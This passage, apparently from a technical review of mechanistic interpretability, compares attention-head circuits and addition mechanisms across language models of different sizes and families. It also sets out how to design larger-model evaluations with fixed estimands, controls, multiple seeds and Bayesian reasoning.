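- *Correct letter heads* attend to the right answer's label and copy it.
- *Uniform heads* attend about equally to all four labels.
- *Single letter heads* attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- *Amplification heads* attend to the last few tokens, late in the model, and may strengthen information that is already there.

The standard methods from small models worked at this size, though their results did not always agree. For the two components with the largest direct effects, swapping activations had a much smaller effect than expected from the direct calculation, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation.

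Lieberum and colleagues had less success explaining what the correct letter heads respond to. A head compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier position, and attends most where the two match best. They compressed these vectors to three dimensions without harming performance. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the right answer's corner. The corners might stand for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on.

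If the heads used only an item's place in the list, the labels should not matter. Changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference, as expected. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced the labels, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and the specific letters A to D. Numbered answers were a poor test because Chinchilla did badly on them.

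The study does not show whether a mechanism persists as models grow, because the smaller models had no working mechanism to compare. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion parameters picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 68% for the full model.

### The same steps in different heads

Comparing circuits across model sizes requires tasks that small models can do. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used four such tasks, including the name task from *Interpretability in the Wild*. They traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens.

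Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in sequences such as the days of the week, lost this role late in training just as a third head became better at it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

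Tigges and colleagues measured the same three steps as in GPT-2 small to check whether the algorithm had also changed. The steps are detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it (the S-inhibition heads) and copying the other name (the name movers). In Pythia, *copy suppression heads* help with the last step by making the repeated name less likely.

Heads of the expected type carried more than 70% of the total effect at the last step and generally more than 50% at each of the others. This held in every model from 160 million parameters up, and throughout training once the circuit had formed. The smallest model did not learn the task.

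This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm persists across a 17-fold range of sizes. But with a share of 50%, there may be other routes that differ between models. The researchers tested the algorithm's persistence on only one task, in models trained on the same data.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) found much less agreement among three models that differ in architecture, training data or both. Each uses about 1 billion parameters per token, though OLMoE has 7 billion in total and uses a different subset for each token. Xu selected heads by where they attend and then replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives the change in accuracy on the name task, in percentage points.

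| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. Xu also tested three other tasks, and no two of the twelve combinations of task and model depended mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree.

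In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers slightly improved accuracy, so Xu concludes that their activity merely accompanies the right answer. Tigges and colleagues had found active name movers throughout the same model family. But the two studies may be about different heads, because Xu required only that a head attend to the right name, while Tigges and colleagues also required it to copy the name and affect the output. Other heads can also compensate when some are removed, as they did in GPT-2 small. Xu's results suggest that this happened in Pythia too, because removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone.

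Accuracy also exaggerates the differences between models. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but reduced the gap between the two names' logits from 3.95 to 0.95. By that measure, which the Pythia study used, these heads matter in OLMoE as well. The choice of measure is less likely to explain the difference in how much the models depend on previous-token heads, since removing those heads ruined Pythia's performance and slightly improved OLMo's.

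In Xu's baseline test, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original study, even though the two studies used very similar sentences. Some detail of the set-up may therefore have affected Xu's results.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

If models of different sizes share mechanisms, a circuit found in a small model should help find the corresponding one in a larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They cite the Chinchilla study as evidence that algorithms persist across model sizes, although that study traced a circuit in only one model.

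Their method starts with a score for how important each head and MLP in the small model is to a task. A learned matrix converts these scores into scores for the larger model's components. The researchers train the matrix by keeping the larger model's high-scoring components intact, disrupting the others, and checking how much its output changes.

Transfer worked best from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the 3-billion-parameter one. For the transferred circuits, the researchers trained the matrix on the other five tasks. The table shows how well the resulting circuits reproduced the larger model's behaviour, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A random matrix scores 0.25.

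| Task | Circuit found directly in the 3B model | Circuit transferred from the 1B model | Transfer with scrambled 1B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The last column is a control, needed because the matrix is trained on the larger model and could succeed without information from the smaller one. Scrambling the small model's scores made little difference on the name task but a large difference on multiple choice and arithmetic, so the small model did supply useful information on those two tasks. The transferred arithmetic circuits also beat the ones found directly, but the direct search was a weak baseline, barely better than a random matrix. Transfer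 was weaker when the models differed more in size, and much poorer in Qwen2.5.

Even successful transfer doesn't establish that the models share a mechanism for a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two search methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. The figures here are from the search method more similar to Shao and colleagues' attribution scores.

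| | Heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's common circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Shao and colleagues' matrix may therefore work on new tasks partly because it has learned which components the larger model needs for almost every task.

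The circuits found also depended on the search method. For the same task, the two methods found whole-component circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If researchers use one search method on a small model and another on a large one, a difference between the circuits is hard to interpret.

Circuits can also vary within one model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject of tasks in three models, and tested whether a circuit found with one version of a task worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, only 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, and another 86 had circuits that worked in one. Researchers who find that a circuit fails to transfer to a larger model need to know how often it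 also fails between versions of the task in the original model.

### Architecture and the number of heads

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with Qwen2.5 by counting how many attention heads must be removed to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task, without considering which heads they are. In Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and *values* (the information it copies). Qwen2.5 uses *grouped query attention*, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

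| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeating random tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between families is larger than the difference between sizes, and Venkatesh concludes that architecture matters more than parameter count. Size still seems to matter in Pythia, where all three counts are higher in the 6.9-billion-parameter model than in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in their training data, tokenizer and training method, so attention may not account for the whole difference.

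The counts may not be comparable either. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven query heads share each set of keys and values. If removing one set disables all seven, six removals could disable 42 heads, more than the 28 removed from Pythia-6.9B.

For both names and facts, the single head whose removal was decisive in the larger Qwen2.5 models was in the first layer, where damage may disrupt the reading of any text. A head that every task needs can look like a very compact circuit for whichever task is being tested. Venkatesh's control doesn't rule this out, because it removed a head from a middle layer. In one of Xu's tests on OLMo 1B, removing random heads from the first layer reduced accuracy at continuing sequences by 57.5 points on average, compared with 81 points for the selected heads.

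These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different aspects of the models. Two models can follow the same steps on the name task but use different heads, need different numbers of them, and depend to different degrees on the backup heads.

### Adding with circles

Researchers have also given apparently conflicting accounts of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number n mainly by the quantities

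n, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T gives a circle on which numbers repeat after T steps. The circle for 10 records the last digit, and the circle for 2 records whether the number is odd or even. The researchers call the whole pattern a helix because it combines circles with a straight line.

On their account, the models add by rotation, as in the clock mechanism. To add 36 and 59 on the circle for 10, a model combines 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn to get 1.5 turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the circle for 100, it combines 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn to get 0.95, the position for 95. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly noisy reading might suggest 94 or 96, but the position for 5 on the circle for 10 rules these out.

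Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, then replacing the activations at that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's real activations. They also found that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum and that later MLPs convert it into the answer.

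They could not find out how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect that the models use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

but could not isolate this calculation. Their evidence for the representation is therefore much better than their evidence for rotation. A model that looked up each sum in a table and stored it as a helix would show the same pattern in its later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the helix for the sum had a weaker effect than in the other two models.

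### One algorithm or a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) argues that language models have no single method for arithmetic. It describes a "bag of heuristics", in which each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and promotes the answers that fit it. The model produces the right answer because many neurons promote it.

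Lindsey and colleagues gave a third account, based on attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95.

These accounts could largely be descriptions of the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 is most active when the sum has a particular last digit, so one researcher could call it part of a circle and another a last-digit heuristic. Claude's last-digit path corresponds to the circle for 10, and its estimate of the size corresponds to the circle for 100 and the straight line. But the accounts differ on how the neurons work together. Rotation requires them to combine the two inputs in a precise way, while a bag of heuristics needs only enough overlapping hints about the answer.

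*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons, that write to the part of the residual stream where the sum appears. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

Some of the 28 neurons look like heuristics when viewed individually. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another when two even numbers make an even sum. But the neurons also form groups with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the outputs within each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. The neurons can therefore be described both as individual heuristics and as groups that compute the sum's position on a circle.

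Feucht and colleagues also found that the model reuses this addition for months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant activations from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Questions with the answer March produced different numbers depending on whether the sum was 3 or 15, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12.

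This counts against a version of the heuristics account in which every neuron promotes the final answer directly, because the neurons produce an intermediate sum that later layers convert. It doesn't prove that the model rotates anything. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons apply one set of weights to one input and a second set to the other, then multiply the results. The trigonometric identities need such products, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons carry them out. On ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs in both sets of weights.

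The calendar result also shows the risk of generalising from toy networks. Small networks trained on modular addition use waves that fit the modulus. Llama also uses waves to add months, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12. Although Llama arranges the months in a circle, that circle plays no apparent part in the addition.

None of these studies shows how the method changes with size. The open models all have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that models of other sizes may learn other algorithms. The method also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama-3.1-8B represents any number up to 999 as one token, whereas Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits and must also have some way of combining them.

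## How to design a larger-model evaluation that adds evidence

The comparisons of circuits and arithmetic mostly used whatever models were available, so a difference between two models often had several possible causes. A researcher who plans the comparison in advance can rule out some of these causes.

Repeating an ablation in a larger model can widen a claim's scope. If removing some attention heads ruins a behaviour at both 400 million and 7 billion parameters, the evidence for the claim comes from more than one network. The larger model may also contain a rival cause that hardly exists in the smaller one, as may have happened with function vector heads.

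Repeating the ablation in a larger model does not make it a proof, because it still covers only the prompts the researcher ran. It also does not single out one explanation. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available interventions cannot distinguish. If two hypotheses predict the same result in models of every size, they stay in the same class however many models the researcher tests.

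### Rats, mice and the extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they find that a substance causes cancer in an animal and want to know whether it also does in people. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses such inferences in *Across the Boundaries*. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* with research on language models in mind.

The simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason it shouldn't. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest where researchers know least. A stricter policy requires that the same mechanism operate in both the animal and humans. But to check this, a biologist would seem to need to know the human mechanism already, which would make the animal study unnecessary. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*.

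Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the chain of steps in the animal, then compare only the stages at which the two species are likely to differ in ways that matter. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but studies found no such effect in mice. Researchers can't ethically dose people to see which animal they resemble, so they compared how the three species break aflatoxins down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in people.

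The same approach can save work in a large model. Suppose someone wants to know whether the circles that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition also explain how Gemma-2-9B adds. The two models split numbers into tokens differently, and Gemma would have to assemble digits into a number, so that stage is the obvious one to compare.

Steel also suggests comparing a late stage when earlier ones can't be observed, if any important earlier difference would show up there. This is risky in neural networks because different algorithms can produce the same late activations, and backup heads can hide the loss of an earlier step.

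Khosrowi, in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that comparative process tracing will help economists extrapolate results from one population to another in typical policy research. Researchers who study open models have an easier task than economists or toxicologists because they can experiment on the target directly, if they can afford it. For closed models and models not yet built, outside researchers again face the extrapolator's circle, in which justifying an extrapolation requires knowledge of the target that would make the extrapolation unnecessary.

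### In what sense two models share a mechanism

A claim that a larger model has "the same" mechanism can mean several things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of correspondence. The examples in the table are for induction heads.

| Correspondence | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both have heads that continue repeated patterns |
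| Developmental | Timing during training | The heads form after a similar number of tokens |
| Positional | Location | The heads are at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | Connections to other components | The heads use the output of previous-token heads |
| Configurational | Geometry | The heads' weights occupy a similar region of weight space |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum and other kinds of correspondence as additional support. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect "layer 3, head 1" to do the same job even in two training runs with the same design and data.

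Trott tested two of the five kinds on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 16 snapshots of each run. For every head, Trott measured the average share of attention from each token to the one before it in ordinary stories.

The heads' timing was more consistent than their location. In all four model sizes, the heads developed strong attention to the previous token after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though this happened slightly earlier and more strongly in larger models. But even among the smallest models, the heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same contrast for heads that help Pythia-14M interpret ambiguous words. The model's performance developed similarly in every run, but the layer containing the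 key heads varied.

Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not establish that they serve the same function in models of different sizes. Testing that would require disturbing the heads at each size and checking whether the output changes in the same way.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two models share an algorithm without first specifying that algorithm. They alter parts of each model that lie outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether the original model's activations are closer to those of its own altered version or the other model. If the two models run the same algorithm, the altered version and the other model should each be closer about half the time, giving a score near 1. If a model is always closer to its own altered version, the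 score is 0.

The method worked on networks built to run one of six known algorithms. On the name task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but at least 0.73 within each family. Sun and Toneva conclude that studying Pythia-160M would be enough to interpret Pythia-2.8B on this task. But they could alter the right parts of Pythia-2.8B only because other researchers had already traced its circuit. Researchers who use the method may not need to interpret the larger circuit, but they would still have to find it.

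### Fix the behaviour, the measure and the prediction

An evaluation should start with a precisely defined behaviour. In all three models they studied, Rai and colleagues found pairs of versions of the name task where the circuit for each version failed on the other. A researcher who changes the sentences when moving to a larger model could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of size.

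The choice of test items can reverse a trend. The table gives more of Venkatesh's counts of the heads that must be removed to disrupt factual recall in Pythia.

| Facts tested | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that the model itself knew | 135 | 36 | 4 |
| The 84 that all three models knew | 135 | 50 | 93 |

The first row shows recall depending on fewer and fewer heads as models grow, while the second shows it depending on more heads at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion. A shared set keeps the questions constant, but it consists of facts that even the smallest model knows. Both choices are acceptable, but the researcher has to pick one before seeing the results.

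In February 2026 Joshi and colleagues argued that researchers should name the *estimand*, the exact quantity that an experiment is meant to measure, along with the interventions that define it. For the name task, one could define the effect of removing a group of heads from model m as

effect(m) = 1 − D(m, heads replaced)/D(m, intact),

where D is the average gap between the two names' logits over a stated population of sentences, and "replaced" means set to the heads' average outputs over another stated population. By this measure, removing the S-inhibition heads in Xu's experiment on OLMoE, which reduced the gap from 3.95 to 0.95, had an effect of 76%. The formula makes clear that the result is about a particular replacement and set of sentences.

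The researcher should next write down a prediction that could fail, such as "the effect will be at least 50% at every size above 160 million parameters, and at least three times the effect of removing random heads". The researcher should also choose the heads or layers using data separate from the test data. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used 128 calibration questions to choose the layers for its interventions, then kept them fixed for a test on 512 others.

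*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) shows why the standard for success should be set before testing. Its researchers declared what would count as a replication, then tested three further versions of a 3-billion-parameter detector, each trained from a different random seed. Only one met the standard. Several individual predictions held in all three, so a looser standard chosen afterwards could have made the replication look successful.

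### Intervene, and give rivals a chance

Finding a similar-looking component in a larger model is much weaker evidence than changing that component and getting the predicted result. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both methods to test whether models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families plan a couplet's rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to in the "rabbit" couplet.

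They first trained probes to predict the final word of the second line from the activations at the line break. In all three families, the signal was stronger in larger models. In Gemma-3, the probe's advantage over one trained on the following token rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. A study with only these probe results would have reported that planning increases with model size.

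Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the couplet ended with the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models used the rhyme word itself when generating the rhyme, and made little or no use of the information at the line break. The largest model tested therefore lacked a mechanism found in a model less than half its size.

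Testing heads one at a time can miss the ones responsible for a behavior. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing any single head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, but replacing five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

Each test also needs random controls and a rival mechanism, as in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads with function vector heads. Random controls should match the candidate heads in number and layer, since removing almost any head from the first layer can badly damage the model's performance. Lan and colleagues also recommend running the whole method on untrained models, because the method is at fault if it still finds the mechanism there.

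Similarity scores need a baseline too. Two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would share between four and five heads on average. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that tie-breaking can also create false agreement. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs and compared the ten highest-scoring heads in different versions. The overlap was high when their program broke ties between heads by a fixed rule, and fell sharply when it broke them at random.

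### Vary size first, then family and seed

Models in one family share most of their training data and design, so a difference between them is more likely to come from size than is a difference between, say, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Even within a family, larger models usually have more layers, wider layers and more heads all at once. After establishing a trend in one family, a researcher can repeat the test in others to see whether the trend depends on the data or architecture. Venkatesh notes that isolating the effect of grouped query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

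One training run at each size can give a misleading trend, because results can vary with the random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a plot of one run per size could show a sudden jump. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

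A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a mechanism forms in 30% of small models, 60% of medium ones and 90% of large ones. A researcher who trains one of each has a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9) of finding it only in the large model, and a 38% chance of finding it in the medium and large models but not the small one. There is also an 11% chance that it will seem to disappear in the medium model and return in the large one.

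Real language models also vary in this way. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The researchers also copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first snapshot that could do a task into the previous snapshot, which recovered most of the ability. They had chosen the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so some recovery was expected. Still, the experiment uses an intervention to link success to attention patterns inside the model.

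The report should give the result at every model size, including those where the prediction failed, alongside the results for the rival and random controls. If a mechanism forms in only some runs, the average effect across all runs may not describe any of them, so it is better to report how many runs have the mechanism and how large the effect is in those runs.

### Ten thousand prompts, one network

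Testing a model on more prompts gives a more precise result for that model, but doesn't show how the result would vary between training runs. Statisticians use the term *pseudoreplication* for counting such repeated measurements as independent cases. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a simulation that sends a million data packets in one run, which is one case observed a million times. The guide suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum.

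Suppose a researcher wants the average effect of an ablation over all training runs of a given design. Let the true effect vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and between prompts within a run with a standard deviation of 40. With R runs and N prompts in total, the standard error is

√(10²/R + 40²/N).

One run tested on 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 10 points, nearly all of it from the first term. Ten runs tested on 100 prompts each give a standard error of 3.4 points, with a tenth as many prompts in total. A researcher who treated the single run's 10,000 prompts as independent cases would report a standard error of 0.4 points, which is 25 times too small.

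The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. A claim only about how Llama-3.1-405B behaves doesn't require other training runs, and the cases are prompts. But similar prompts may not be independent. Ma and Rui drew 100 samples for each measurement from only five pairs of prompts, so they calculated their uncertainty across the five pairs. For Gemma-3-27B, this gave a range of 48% to 78%.

Two recent papers treat the training run as the unit of analysis for claims about training in general. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts snapshots of one run as repeated measurements of that run, and *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) counts interventions on one network as repeated measurements of that network.

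### How far a result should move the odds

Bayes' rule can be used to compare designs. The odds in favour of a claim after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false.

Suppose the odds are even that a mechanism found in a small model is general, meaning that most models of the same kind use it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the predicted ablation effect would appear in a larger model with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is general and 0.3 if it isn't. The effect is three times as likely if the mechanism is general, so seeing it would raise the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

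A second success at another size in the same model family should count for less than the first, because a quirk of the family's data or code could have produced both. If the second success has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds rise from 3:1 to 4.5:1, or 82%. Treating the two tests as independent would give 9:1, or 90%, which is overconfident.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the mechanism is general |
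|---|---|---|
| Similar head found, no intervention | 0.95/0.8 ≈ 1.19 | 54% |
| Predicted ablation effect appears | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 75% |
| It appears again at a related size | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 82% |
| It appears in one model under stricter controls | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 90% |
| Predicted ablation effect does not appear | 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14 | 13% |

Finding a similar head hardly changes the odds because large models have so many heads that one is likely to look similar whether or not the mechanism is general. The ablation is more informative largely because it can fail, and a failure would reduce the probability to 13%.

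The fourth row assumes that better controls reduce the chance of a false success from 0.3 to 0.1, which in this example adds more evidence than testing a second model size. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but random controls give some idea of how often heads with no special role would pass the test.

### Compute and access

Planning the test in advance also reduces the number of runs needed. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, so removing them one at a time on 500 prompts would take about 2.6 million runs. Testing one group of candidates, one rival group, 20 random groups and the intact model on the same prompts takes 11,500 runs. Audits by He and colleagues showed that certifying a success rate may take more runs, especially when the rate is close to the threshold.

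Compute is no longer much of an obstacle for models of moderate size. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, found circuits in models from six families, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each search took 86 to 366 seconds.

Much larger models have to run on many processors at once. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool released in April 2026, works with open models of up to a trillion parameters. Testing three lie-detection probes on 371 samples took its developers about two minutes for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and four and a half minutes for Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters and needed four machines with four high-end processors each. The tool reads and changes only the residual stream unless users extend it, so it is better suited to steering than to removing particular attention heads.

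Methods that first train a sparse autoencoder or replacement network need far more data. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of collecting activations on 3 billion tokens. This would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second and a little over a day at 30,000, but reaching the higher speed with a very large model requires specialised software.

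Researchers without such machines can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs open models and lets users change the models' activations remotely. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the available models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users can develop an experiment on a small model on their own computer and then run the same code on a large one. This makes it easier to keep the intervention identical across sizes. NDIF offers free computing to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can use the software on their own hardware.

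Repeated training runs are harder to get than large models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, but the largest model has only 410 million parameters. To study larger models with less compute than full training runs need, Zhao and colleagues randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of trained Qwen2.5 models, then continued training from 80 different starting points. With the same mix of data, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer multiple-choice questions in some runs but not others, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently. This method keeps most of the network's original training, so it probably understates how much complete training runs would differ.

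Outsiders can check whether the outputs of closed models such as Claude and Gemini match those expected from a proposed mechanism, but only the developers and people they give access to can intervene on the models' internals.
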